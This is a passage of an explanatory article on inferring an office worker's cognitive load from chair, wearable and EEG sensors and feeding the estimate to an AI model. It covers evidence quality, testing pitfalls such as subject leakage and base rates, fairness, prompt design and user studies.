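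More recent work has mostly turned to engagement, meaning how involved a person feels in what is happening. Wu and colleagues recorded 46 people in 14 real meetings at a university. The participants then watched a video of their meeting and marked how engaged they had been and what mood they had been in. People who shifted about more tended to report more engagement, but the correlation was only 0.20 for individuals and 0.32 for whole groups, where 1 is a perfect match. The position of the centre of pressure had no reliable link with engagement. Movement was about as closely related to how energised people felt, but it did not show whether their mood was pleasant or unpleasant.

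A correlation of 0.20 can matter to a researcher studying hundreds of minutes of meetings, but it is far too weak for deciding whether the handler should get her messages right now. Wu and colleagues warn that extra movement may come from fatigue, discomfort or attention to something else. The person running a meeting moves differently from those listening, and some groups and cultures are more physically expressive than others.

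*Rethinking Assessment* (De Pinho André, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the body as a "compass" for engagement, but shows only that the team's chair records properly, in one-hour sessions with six volunteers. The team plans to test the link with engagement in 25 people. The paper also cites a 2003 study by Mota and Picard that classified learners' engagement with 82.3 per cent accuracy and found sequences of movement more informative than any single posture. The meeting study similarly found that movement mattered and position did not. Even a chair that measured engagement reliably would not solve the handler's problem, because a person can be engaged under little mental load, as in an easy conversation, or so overloaded that she has stopped trying.

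### Estimating load from a headset's movements

The best numbers come from a 2026 experiment reported in *SensCogAR*. Melo, Akinci and colleagues asked people to solve tangram puzzles, in which seven flat pieces have to form a given shape, while sitting at a table and wearing a Microsoft HoloLens 2 augmented-reality headset and a wristband. The participants spent 15 minutes on easy puzzles, which showed the outline of every piece, and 15 minutes on hard ones, which hid most outlines. The researchers then used models to classify half-minute stretches of data as coming from easy or hard puzzles.

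For the 21 people with complete movement data, the best model was right 88.6 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was also 0.886, where 1 is perfect. Each person's data came from outside the training set, a safeguard called a leave-one-person-out test. The wristband's pulse, skin conductance and temperature readings reached only 59 per cent on their own, barely better than tossing a coin, and adding them to the movement data made the result worse. (The wristband was the Empatica E4, which had also done poorly in the device comparison by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues.)

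Eye movements accounted for 54 per cent of the model's reliance on its features, hand movements for 24 per cent and head movements for 22 per cent. The experiment's success therefore came largely from eye tracking, and posture in the ordinary sense contributed little.

A more serious doubt is whether the model detected load or only the type of puzzle. An easy puzzle took 32 seconds on average and a hard one more than three minutes. People in the easy session were constantly picking up pieces, finishing puzzles and pressing the space bar for the next, while in the hard session they presumably spent much longer looking and trying arrangements. A model could distinguish the sessions by this rhythm alone, without measuring mental effort. Participants rated the hard puzzles as more mentally demanding on NASA-TLX, so load did differ, but in this design it changed together with rhythm.

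Melo and colleagues accept that movement depends heavily on the task and that their two difficulty levels were unusually far apart. Their approach looks promising for seated assembly work, where a headset may already be showing the instructions. But the handler moves very differently when she reads a policy and types a letter than people do when they move puzzle pieces. To use the method for her, a builder would need new training data, ideally from the same kind of claim at several levels of difficulty.

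### Does thinking make people sway?

People who try to stand still sway slightly, and their centre of pressure shifts. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a demanding mental task disturbs balance, as it should if balance and thinking draw on the same limited resources.

In *Postural stability reveals cognitive load of holding an intention in mind* (Haas, Chicherio and colleagues, 2025), 53 younger and 47 older adults stood on a Wii Balance Board, a games accessory with force sensors, while they indicated which way arrows on a screen pointed. In some versions of the task, they also had to remember to respond differently to a red arrow. Their centre of pressure travelled further in every version than when they stood looking at the screen with no task.

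Making the task harder had much less effect on sway. Between the easiest and hardest versions, the older adults' average reaction time nearly doubled, from 387 to 763 milliseconds, while their average sway rose by only about 7 per cent. The comparison with plain standing also has weaknesses. People pressed buttons only during the tasks, and the task recordings lasted five minutes, against one minute for plain standing. Sway was measured by adding up distance, so longer recordings give higher totals unless the analysis corrects for duration.

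Sakaki, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Difference of Sensory Modality in Cognitive Task on Postural Control*, found the opposite. Twenty-three young adults stood with their feet together and saw or heard a digit every two seconds, which they had to add to the one before. Their centre of pressure stayed within a smaller area during the arithmetic than without it. More of their side-to-side movement was also rapid, and Sakaki and colleagues think people had probably stiffened their muscles, so the smaller area may not mean better balance.

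Haas and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found more sway, less sway or no change under mental load, so someone building an assistant could find support for almost any rule linking sway to load. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. When a stiff body makes small, quick movements, the centre of pressure can travel a long way within a small area, so measures of distance and area can give different results. Age and the type of task probably matter too.

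Both experiments tested people only while they were standing. A standing person has to keep balancing, whereas a chair mostly keeps the handler balanced, so the results are a weak basis for interpreting readings from a seat cushion. They might apply to someone at a standing desk, although people lean on the desk and shift their feet.

Evidence from seated people is no clearer. Bibbo and colleagues cite a study in which people sat most still when they were tired, while Wu and colleagues cite research that links fidgeting and frequent shifts in posture to fatigue or low mood. When the handler goes still at four o'clock, she might be concentrating or exhausted.

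### Other reasons for sitting still or moving

Pain is another possible explanation, and it is common in offices. Oliosi and colleagues followed ten tax officials with chronic neck or back pain through three working days. On some measures, those in more pain moved their trunks in a less varied way, perhaps to protect their spines. With so few people and so many measures, some of these correlations could be due to chance, but a model that treated reduced movement as a sign of concentration might be detecting back pain instead. Time of day matters too. In the same project's data on 40 office workers, posture became more variable from morning to afternoon.

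The chair affects the readings. *Effects of a Dynamic Chair on Chair Seat Motion* compared a chair with a swinging seat to a static one while people read, made calls, typed and wrote by hand, and found that the swinging seat travelled further. Backrest angle, seat height and armrests also change the pressure pattern. If a colleague borrows the handler's chair and lowers the seat, a baseline recorded the day before could become useless.

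Habit also affects posture. In the office test by Teixeira and colleagues, the time spent in each posture differed greatly between people, and several often leaned forward at their computers. A posture that indicates intense effort in one person may be how someone else normally reads email.

Such mistakes are more serious for disabled people. Odesola and colleagues point out that models trained on healthy volunteers may label the most comfortable posture of a wheelchair user, or of someone with a muscle or joint disorder, as unhealthy. If the software also inferred mental state from posture, it could label the same person inattentive or overloaded all day.

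Comparing each worker with a personal baseline deals with part of this, because the baseline already includes habits and lasting disabilities. It does not account for a back that hurts one day and not the next. A link between movement and load may also simply reflect what the person is doing, since the four-sensor chair built by Cheng and colleagues could recognise typing. The handler's assistant can usually identify the activity from the software she has open.

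On this evidence, a builder should not use the cushion to estimate the worker's cognitive load. It could still supply the movement data needed to interpret her heart readings, by showing when she has just sat down.

### Posture sensing for the sake of the back

Posture sensors have a more straightforward use in ergonomics, the fitting of work to the body. The software only has to recognise how someone is sitting and for how long, and it can base its advice on what is known about strain on the spine and muscles. The chair by Teixeira and colleagues vibrates when a worker has held a high-risk posture, such as slumping without back support, for four minutes, or a moderate-risk one for 15 minutes. Even someone sitting well should take a break within two hours.

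All ten workers in the office test said they had used the feedback to adjust how they sat, and seven wanted to keep using the chair. Yet the recommended upright posture was not consistently the most common, so the alerts may have changed habits less than the workers' answers suggest. The test lasted a week, which is too short to show whether the chair helps people's backs.

The person in the chair can control this kind of system herself. *Ergonomic Innovation* describes a set of cushions and lights that fits different chairs, with a phone app for choosing the type and frequency of alerts. Odesola and colleagues pass a user's posture history to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes personal advice on sitting. The handler's assistant could use her posture history to suggest a walk after a long stretch at her desk, without estimating her cognitive load. She can ignore the suggestion if it is wrong.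 Anyone with the readings could still tell when her chair was empty, so the readings should stay on a device she controls.

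## Building a load estimate and testing whether it is right

Suppose the insurer gives the claims handler a watch and lets the software see what kind of task she has open. A builder still has to turn those inputs into a load estimate and check whether it is right for people like her. Building the model is now fairly routine, but testing it is harder because ordinary-looking choices about the test can make a mediocre model look almost perfect.

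### From readings to a trained model

The builder first collects stretches of sensor data, each with a label such as "low load" or "high load". The labels can come from asking people how hard they are working, or from giving them tasks of known difficulty. Asking people suits ordinary work but interrupts it. In a field study at SAP, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had developers fill in a paper form, which stayed visible on the desk as a reminder without taking over the screen.

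Next, the builder removes stretches of data that movement has spoiled. The SAP researchers used the wristband's motion sensor for this, with a separate threshold for each person and day. They cut the stretches with the most movement and filled the gaps with values estimated from the readings on either side. They also compared six ways of cleaning the pulse signal, which all led to similar results, and chose the one that kept the most tasks. But if the handler fidgets when she is under pressure, cleaning may remove the moments that matter.

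Software then cuts the signal into windows, often 60 seconds long, and computes features for each. Windows can overlap, which produces many more examples without adding any people. In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained their model on skin conductance recordings from 14 of 15 people at a time. Starting a new window every quarter of a second gave them about 114,000 training windows from those 14 people, compared with 479 without overlap.

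The builder usually corrects the features for each person's baseline and must choose which data to calculate it from. On the handler's first morning, the software has no usual readings to compare with, so it can borrow averages from other people, or she can sit through a calibration period first. A researcher with a finished recording can instead average all of it, including data from after the moment in question, which no live system can do. Chai and colleagues read 50 published studies that all used the same recordings, and only five stated where the figures for the baseline correction came from.

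Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Most models also have settings that the builder must choose, such as how many features to include. Picking the settings that score best on the test data is in effect training on that data, so the score will be too high.

### Keeping each person on one side of the test

Suppose 20 handlers each contribute a few hundred windows. The easy way to make a test set is to shuffle all the windows and set a fifth of them aside, but then nearly every test window closely resembles one in the training data. If a new window starts every 15 seconds, it shares 45 of its 60 seconds with the one before.

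Shuffling also lets the model rely on traits that identify individual people. Suppose our handler has unusually dry skin and rates most of her tasks as demanding. A model can learn that very low skin conductance goes with "high load". That rule works well on the rest of her windows but fails on the next employee with dry skin. Researchers call this subject leakage, because information about the test subjects has leaked into training.

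A leave-one-person-out test checks a model only on people whose data was not used to train it. With 20 people, the builder trains the model 20 times, each time on 19 of them, and tests it on the person left out. The average of the 20 results is a much better guide to how the model will do for someone new than a test on people whose data was used in training.

A model can score much higher when the test data includes people it was trained on than when it doesn't. Chai and colleagues trained a network to tell stress, amusement and a neutral state apart. With shuffled windows, which let data from the same person appear in both training and test sets, its F1 score was 0.997, where 1 is perfect. In a leave-one-person-out test, which uses only people excluded from training, the same network scored 0.579.

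Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, found much the same with cognitive load. They measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 38 people who were driving in a simulator while doing a memory task at three levels of difficulty. With shuffled, overlapping windows, their best models were right essentially 100 per cent of the time. Without the overlap, the best result was still 97 per cent. When they tested on people whose data had not been used in training, the best of their many set-ups was right 56 per cent of the time, where guessing among three equally common levels would give 33. Most of the inflated accuracy therefore came from testing on people the model had trained on, which a vendor's promise of non-overlapping windows does not rule out.

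The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2025), the best model's F1 fell from 0.426 to 0.307 when the tested person's data was excluded from training. Leakage doesn't explain every gap. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) used wristband data to distinguish cognitive load from rest, and reports 98.5 per cent accuracy on one test but 49.9 per cent in a leave-one-person-out test. The paper describes both tests as keeping the people in the training and test data separate, which leaves the difference unexplained.

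These mistakes are common across science. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found data leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines.

A model can also pass the stricter test. *ErgoAssist* (2026) reports 90 per cent leave-one-person-out accuracy for a wearable EEG device that distinguished rest from an active task, which is good evidence that a cheap headset can detect a real difference in people whose data did not train the model. But rest and activity are easy to tell apart. The handler is hardly ever at rest during working hours, and her assistant needs to detect when she has gone from busy to overloaded.

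Results from testing on a person left out of the training data may not carry over to an office, because that person usually did the same tasks in the same room with the same device as everyone else. The test can also be too strict if the assistant will have several weeks of the handler's own data. In that case, a fairer test is to train on her early weeks and test on later ones.

### What an F1 score of 0.91 means

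F1 combines two questions. Of the windows that the model labelled "high", how many really were high? This share is called precision. Of the windows that really were high, how many did the model find? This is recall, also known as sensitivity. If TP is the number of high windows the model found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number it missed, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

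With several levels of load, researchers compute F1 for each level and average the results. In a weighted F1, common levels count for more.

Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich (2025), in *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification*, report some of the best scores from outside the laboratory. Ten university students wore an Empatica E4 wristband and an EEG headband for about eight hours each, half in a quiet university office and half in places they chose themselves. Even there, the researchers set the activities, which included a spot-the-difference game for relaxation, and reading and summarising a text to impose cognitive load. The students rated their mental workload after each activity.

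In leave-one-person-out tests, weighted F1 reached 0.91 for two levels of load, 0.77 for three and 0.54 for five. Some decline is expected, since a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more levels. Yet no single feature correlated significantly with load across the ten students, and the average correlations rarely exceeded 0.08.

These findings are compatible because a model can combine features that are weak on their own. People may also respond differently from one another, in which case averaging across them hides relationships that exist within individuals. Some features reached correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 within individual students.

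But the headline scores are the top of a very wide range. The lowest were 0.33, 0.18 and 0.14. When Anders and colleagues also gave the models the type of activity, the scores averaged 0.72, 0.45 and 0.34, which is a more realistic picture of what a new user could expect. They used data from all ten students to choose which of 754 features to keep for the smaller models, so the test data influenced those models. They acknowledge that this risks overfitting, or fitting the quirks of one dataset.

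Weighted F1 can also make a model look better than it is. If 90 of 100 windows are low load and 10 are high, a model that labels every window low has a weighted F1 of 0.85 but never detects high load. A high score for a student who gave nearly every activity the same rating would therefore be weak evidence that the sensors can detect load. Anyone who receives a weighted score should ask for the F1 of the high-load class by itself.

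### Four days of ordinary work at SAP

The study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues is closer to the handler's situation, because the developers did their own work. At two sites in California in spring 2025, they recorded when each task began and ended and whether they used generative AI, and rated their cognitive load on a seven-point scale. The 382 tasks come from 21 developers, after the researchers dropped one person who had not followed the instructions.

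They asked how well facts about the work explained the variation in the ratings, and how much the body measures added, rather than classifying moments as high or low. This is the right question for a builder, since facts about the work are easy to collect without a sensor.

Facts about the work explained 32.4 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the kind of task mattered most. Developers rated programming and similar work about 0.6 points higher than meetings and other collaboration, and about 1.4 points higher than everything else. An extra hour on a task was associated with a rating about 0.4 points higher. Tasks in which developers used generative AI were rated about one point higher than other tasks, after allowing for the kind of task and its length. Adding stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings, raised the share of variation explained to 45.9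 per cent.

Adding the heart, skin conductance and skin temperature measures all at once raised the share explained by 1.9 percentage points, which is small whether or not it is statistically significant. The p-value was 0.052, meaning that if the body measures carried no extra information, a result at least this strong would turn up about five times in a hundred. That narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but a second analysis that treated the ratings as ranks instead of evenly spaced numbers gave a p-value of 0.028.

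The improvement came almost entirely from the link between steadier skin temperature and higher load, about a quarter of a point for each standard deviation. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues mention a steady posture and stable surroundings as possible reasons. The wristband may be detecting that someone absorbed in a hard problem has stayed at her desk.

The developers mostly chose when to use generative AI and may have turned to it for the hardest tasks, so the extra point for those tasks does not show that AI made the work harder. Three broad categories of work cannot capture such differences in difficulty. Checking and correcting the AI's output may also take effort, though when asked in general, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort than working without it. An experiment that assigned AI use at random could settle whether AI adds to the load.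 This matters to the handler because the assistant might be causing some of the load it is supposed to relieve.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that load information from wearables is currently better suited to evaluating tools and workflows across many people than to judging individuals or automating workplace decisions. Using a wristband to time one handler's messages is a less suitable use, because it automates a decision about an individual.

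### Would a model of her own do better?

Supporters of wearables can reply that people's bodies respond to load differently. The SAP analysis let each developer have a different average rating, but it assumed that a given rise in heart rate meant the same change in load for everyone. A personalised model, trained on one person's data, could capture that her skin cools under load, even if her colleague's heart speeds up instead.

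There is some evidence for this. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report that personalised models did best at predicting load in an earlier set of SAP data, though they give no figures. Among the ten students, the best personalised models did better than the best general ones with five levels of load (F1 scores of 0.72 against 0.54), worse with three (0.64 against 0.77) and about the same with two (0.92 against 0.91). The paper's title favours general models, but with so few people and only the best scores to compare, the results are weak evidence for either kind.

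A more modest form of personalisation keeps one general model and corrects its inputs for each person's baseline. When Chai and colleagues did this, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for a network trained from scratch, and from 0.58 to 0.70 for one that had first learned to recognise spoiled signals. Both gains relied on each person's complete recording, so a live system would probably gain less. On a second dataset, with 26 people, the same correction made almost no difference.

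A personal baseline is still worth having, since it takes the handler little effort. For a fully personal model, she would have to rate her load many times a day, perhaps for weeks, to provide enough examples, and the builder would then have to check that the model still worked the following month.

### Self-ratings as a yardstick

Another objection to the SAP result is that the ratings may be inaccurate. Khan and colleagues list several weaknesses of self-reports. People have to stop working to give them and must reconstruct their effort from memory. They also use the scale differently from one another and may give the answer they think looks good. The SAP tasks lasted about 50 minutes on average, and each received a single rating. If a developer struggled for ten minutes and found the other forty easy, a sensor could have tracked both periods accurately and still not matched the rating.

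This objection is fair, so the study cannot rule out a useful signal at shorter timescales. But the ratings were not just noise, because the facts about the work explained a third of their variation, though some of that third may reflect shared beliefs about which work is demanding. The objection also weakens the case for sensors as much as the case against them, because ratings too poor to disprove a load estimate cannot confirm one either.

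Builders can avoid ratings by labelling the data according to the conditions people worked under. SWELL, a well-known dataset, makes this possible for office work. It contains recordings of 25 people who sorted email and edited documents in a laboratory, sometimes undisturbed, sometimes interrupted and sometimes under time pressure. In *Synheart Capacity*, Debele, Ademtew and Goytom (2026), who work at the company Synheart AI, trained a model on the heart and skin conductance data of the 21 people whose signals were good enough.

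In their leave-one-person-out tests, the model distinguished the undisturbed condition from the two harder ones, which they call stress, with 70.0 per cent balanced accuracy, and from time pressure alone, which they call effort, with 72.2 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of high and low periods that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Participants did similar office tasks in each condition, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising the task, as it may have done in the tangram experiment. But the labels record only which condition each person was in, and some people may not have minded the interruptions. Participants' ratings of effort and stress correlated at only 0.37, and during the interruptions, 15 of the 25 reported high effort with low stress. An assistant trained on the "stress" labels might therefore offer relief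 to a handler who was working hard but not stressed.

### Moving to new people and new devices

Even a good leave-one-person-out result comes from a single study. A tougher check is to test a finished model on people recruited later, with other devices. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this for stress in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*. They recorded 35 students who rested and then counted backwards in sevens, heard sudden loud noises and held a hand in ice water. They then applied models they had trained on earlier data.

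The researchers measured performance with AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen stressful moment a higher score than a randomly chosen restful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the counting task, the old heart model scored 0.968 with a Garmin watch and 0.961 with a Polar chest strap. Models trained from scratch on the new students did no better. This is encouraging because the old model had never been trained on Garmin data.

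When the noises and the ice water were included, the same model's score fell to about 0.75 on the Garmin, probably because it had been trained only on mental arithmetic. An older model that combined heart and skin conductance data from the Empatica E4 scored 0.723 on the counting task, while a new model scored 0.953 with the same device. The older model did worse than guessing for at least a quarter of the students. A change of watch or a software update could hurt performance in a similar way at the insurer, so either should trigger a new test.

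The difference between laboratory and office is larger still. Laboratory studies compare long rest with hard arithmetic, people sit still, and the researcher knows exactly when each task began. The SAP developers moved about, had feelings about their work and went from one moderately demanding task to another. So the high laboratory scores and the contribution of 1.9 points in the field can both be correct.

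### How often an alert is right

Suppose the handler is overloaded in 10 of every 100 windows, and the model flags 80 per cent of the overloaded windows (its sensitivity) and leaves 80 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not overloaded | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The model raises 26 alerts, of which 8 (31 per cent) are right. As with the handler's low heart readings, most alerts are false because she is rarely overloaded. A vendor could truthfully call this model 80 per cent accurate, but software that never raised an alert would be 90 per cent accurate.

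F1 also changes with the proportion of overloaded windows, even when the model stays the same. In a laboratory test with 50 overloaded windows and 50 others, this model would find 40 of the overloaded windows, miss 10 and raise 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. In the office, its F1 for overload is 0.44.

On the SWELL data, the model by Debele and colleagues had a sensitivity of 80 per cent for effort, but its specificity was 65 per cent rather than 80. In the handler's office, it would raise about 40 alerts per 100 windows, of which 8 would be correct.

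A builder can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the model gives an alert. If that lowered sensitivity to 50 per cent and raised specificity to 95 per cent, there would be between nine and ten alerts, and about half would be right, but the model would miss half of the overload. Waiting for three high windows in a row also helps, though less than it would if the windows were independent, because the causes of false alarms, such as a warm room, persist from one window to the next.

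All of this depends on how often the handler is really overloaded. The builder has to estimate that from a trial in her office, and the rate may differ between a quiet week and the week after a storm.

### Who gets the errors

Average accuracy hides the people for whom a model fails, and their assistant works badly every day, however well it works for their colleagues. In the SWELL analysis, balanced accuracy, averaged over stress and effort, ranged from 45 per cent for one person to 98 per cent for another. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) studied physical activities at work rather than load. It found accuracies from 61.9 to 88.7 per cent and argues that the worst result is the one that matters for deployment.

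The errors may also fall more heavily on some groups. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) cites research in which bodily responses to stress varied with gender, age, socioeconomic status and health. There are plausible reasons to expect trouble with sensors too:

- Darker skin absorbs more of the light from an optical pulse sensor, which can weaken the signal.
- Heart rate variability tends to fall with age, so an older worker may look loaded by a younger person's standard.
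- Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, slow the heart and dampen its response to effort.
- A tremor can look like movement that spoils the signal, and the cleaning step may then discard much of a disabled worker's data.

Even a personal baseline doesn't help if medication has flattened the response that the model is looking for.

The studies in this section provide little evidence about these groups. Anders and colleagues excluded pregnant women, people with hypertension and anyone who regularly took medication for a neurological condition, in which they included depression. In the study by Amin and colleagues, 29 of the 35 students were aged 22 or younger. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues did not record the developers' age or gender, to protect their privacy. These were reasonable decisions for research, but a 58-year-old handler who takes blood pressure tablets cannot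 assume that the published accuracy applies to her.

Small trials can miss such failures. If a model fails badly for one person in ten, a trial with ten people has a 35 per cent chance of including nobody it fails for. With 30 people, the chance is about 4 per cent. The same arithmetic applies within each group, and a group of three people has a sample size of three even if they contribute thousands of windows.

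### Tests to demand before deployment

An insurer, or a works council that has to approve the system, should ask the builder for the following:

1. A field study with people who do the same job, using the device and software version on offer. No person's data should appear in both training and test sets, unless the product will learn from each user, in which case the test should use later weeks.
2. A list of the models and settings the builder tried, and a final result on people whose data played no part in choosing among them.
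3. An account of where the personal baseline comes from and how long a new user must wait for a usable estimate.
4. A comparison with a model that knows only the kind of task and how long it has lasted. If the sensors add nothing noticeable, the insurer should leave them out.
5. The expected number of alerts a day and the share that will be right, at the rate of overload found in that office.
6. The result for every person in the trial, without names, and a rule for switching the estimate off when it does not work for someone.
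7. Missed overloads, false alarms and the share of unusable data, broken down by skin tone, age, medication and disability, with the number of people in each group. Participants should give these details voluntarily to an independent tester, who passes on only group results large enough to protect individuals. Where a group is too small for a reliable figure, the builder should report the error rate as unknown.

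## Connecting the load estimate to an assistant

If the handler's load estimate passes its tests, the builder then has to decide what to send to the language model and what the assistant may change in response. Even a correct estimate can be useless to the handler if the assistant responds to it clumsily.

### What the language model receives

The quickest method is to write the sensor numbers into the prompt, the text that a language model receives with each request. Gellisch and Burr did this with GPT-4. Their software discarded implausible beat intervals (under 300 milliseconds or over 2,000), smoothed out isolated spikes and passed on heart rate and four measures of its variability. For the claims handler, the software might add this to her question about a flood claim:

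> Heart data for the last 60 seconds: heart rate 74 beats a minute, RMSSD 28.7 ms. Take the user's state into account when you answer.

The prompt leaves out her usual RMSSD, whether she has just climbed the stairs, and what the model should do if she is overloaded. The model has to fill these gaps from general knowledge. It might shorten its answer, suggest a breathing exercise or do nothing, and its response might differ next time. In the demonstration, GPT-4 calculated averages and ranges from 200 beat intervals and described the recording as normal, which is much easier than judging how hard someone is thinking.

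Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroChat*, send a single number instead. Their AI tutor calculates an engagement score from an EEG headband and includes it in every request. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, gives a widely used formula for engagement, which compares the strength of three EEG frequency bands:

$$E=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\theta}$$

Beta is the fastest of the three bands. If beta is 6, alpha 7 and theta 5, engagement is 6/(7 + 5), or 0.5. But theta tends to rise with cognitive load. If a hard claim raised theta to 8 and left the other bands unchanged, engagement would fall to 6/(7 + 8), or 0.4, and an assistant might try to make the work more stimulating for a handler who was already overloaded.

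Zhang proposes a separate classifier, which passes on a label and no numbers. Every second, it would assign the last five seconds of EEG and eye-tracking data to one of five states: high attention, stable attention, dropping attention, cognitive overload or distraction. Each state selects a prepared set of instructions. High attention brings long technical explanations, and overload brings short summaries and encouragement to take a break. The handler's prompt might contain:

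> Estimated state: cognitive overload. Answer in at most three bullet points, with the decision first. Offer the details separately.

This is a plan for a study of 20 students and has no results yet. One weakness is that the classifier might learn to recognise copying instead of dropping attention, because Zhang intends to collect the examples of dropping attention while people repeatedly copy the same sentence or digits.

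Labels still have practical advantages. A builder can test the classifier by itself and replace the language model without starting again. *GuideAI* (Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for its AI tutor because raw number streams add noise and take up space in the prompt. Wei's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, reports that in pilot studies labels made an assistant's behaviour more stable and easier to check. In Wei's system, EmotivChat, program code selects the instructions, so the language model never has to interpret brain data.

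A label can also hide a mistake. GuideAI scores states such as stress and cognitive load with

$$D=\frac{\sum w_i q_i |z_i|}{\sum w_i q_i}$$

where zᵢ is the distance of a reading from the person's baseline in standard deviations, wᵢ is the weight of that measure and qᵢ is the quality of the signal. The vertical bars remove the minus sign. The handler's earlier RMSSD reading of 28.7 milliseconds, 1.7 standard deviations below her baseline, therefore counts the same as a reading of 55.3, which is equally far above it. Yet a low RMSSD usually accompanies strain and a high one relaxation. Followed literally, the formula could produce the label "high stress" for someone who is unusually calm, and the language model would have no way to notice.

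In *GazeMind*, the language model does the classifier's job. It receives a table of seven eye measures for each of the last five seconds, with a rule for the current task, a profile of the user and three similar samples from other people, already labelled. A shortened version for the handler might be:

> The user is reading. Over the last five seconds, her pupil size was 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 above average. During reading, wider pupils suggest higher load. Her pupils vary little. A similar sample was labelled high load. Classify her load as low, moderate or high, and explain why.

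Given only the eye measures and their definitions, GPT-4o chose the right one of three levels 39.6 per cent of the time and tended to choose "high". Added context raised accuracy to 45.3 per cent with the task rule, 49.1 with the user profile and 62.7 with the labelled samples. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one may need less context. The system also needs information about the user's task, because its rules for estimating load from eye measures differ between tasks. As load rises, people's eyes jump about less when they read but more when they play a fast card game.

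Each estimate took about two seconds. A small model that could run on the user's own device took under half a second, but accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent. The output is only a label, and GazeMind proposes changes in an assistant's behaviour but does not test any.

A label with fixed instructions seems the best choice for the handler. The builder should add "no estimate" to the low, moderate and high options so that the assistant behaves normally when a watch strap is loose.

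### What to change, and the price of a mistake

If the software misses an overload, the handler is mostly no worse off than she would be without sensors, unless she has stopped muting notifications herself because she relies on the assistant to do it. A false alarm, however, changes her work for no reason, and the harm depends on what the assistant does.

| Change | Cost when she is not overloaded | Way to limit the cost |
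|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | She misses an exclusion in the policy, or has to ask for the rest | Keep the full answer one click away |
| Slower pace, one step at a time | She clicks through steps she could have read at once | Add a button that displays every step |
| Easier content | The assistant drops a distinction on which the claim depends | Never remove figures, exclusions or deadlines |
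| Holding messages | A fraud warning arrives late, or a colleague waits | Let urgent messages through and release the rest after a fixed time |
| Suggesting a break | It breaks her concentration, and she learns to ignore it | Wait until she closes the claim, and suggest it once |

A rough calculation helps in choosing among these. With the model from the earlier example, 8 of 26 alerts were right and 18 were wrong. If a change is worth B to the handler when the alert is right and costs her C when it is wrong, it does more good than harm only if

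$$8B>18C,\quad\text{or}\quad B>2.25\,C$$

Moving details behind a click probably meets this condition, but removing them probably doesn't, because the harm from one missed exclusion could outweigh the benefit of many shorter answers.

The assistant's behaviour also depends on the rule that triggers a change. GuideAI acts only when the deviation is large, the model's confidence is reasonably high and the deviation lasts for three consecutive windows. The text version of EmotivChat compares average stress in the ten seconds after each reply with that of the previous round and reacts to a change of 5 per cent. Someone whose stress stays high from one round to the next would therefore get the "normal" label.

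### What happened when people used them

Four adaptive assistants provide the most direct evidence. Three responded to real-time signals. The fourth, the stress-support chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), used daily summaries from an Oura ring, so it is better evidence about conversations informed by a wearable than about timing help to the minute.

| System | People and activity | Signals | Comparison |
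|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChat | 24 people learning with an AI tutor | EEG | An ordinary chatbot |
| GuideAI | 25 people studying statistics, machine learning or biology, each in both conditions | Gaze, heart, posture and handwritten notes | The same sensors, without adaptation |
| EmotivChat | 31 people designing images and 29 listing ideas, each in both conditions | EEG | The same headset, with its labels ignored |
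| MEM-STRESS | 60 adults chatting every other day for four weeks | Sleep, heart and activity data | A chatbot that remembered only conversations, and no ring |

People mostly responded well to adaptation. NeuroChat raised engagement. GuideAI's users rated it 5.40 out of 7 for adapting to their pace, against 4.65 for the ordinary version, though they did not reliably enjoy it more. In EmotivChat's image task, image ratings rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. In the MEM-STRESS study, 44 per cent of participants with a ring praised the chatbot's tailored responses, compared with 14 per cent of those without one.

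People can like an assistant or be engaged by it without learning more. The University of Warwick's *NeuroChat*, a summary of the tutor project, lists the lack of immediate improvement in learning among its challenges. MIT Media Lab describes another experiment, in which 50 people learned nuclear safety procedures with one of three versions of a chatbot. The adaptive version produced the highest engagement, measured by EEG, but people learned much more from the unrestricted version than from the adaptive version or the other constrained one. A builder who tuned the assistant to maximise engagement could have chosen a version that taught people less.

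GuideAI has the best learning results. Its users scored 75 per cent on problem-solving questions after studying text, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary version. After studying images, they scored 78 per cent, compared with 48 per cent. The gain was 11 points with audio and only 4 with video. Recall improved by about 20 points with images and audio but hardly at all with text and video. Mental demand fell by about half a point on a seven-point version of NASA-TLX.

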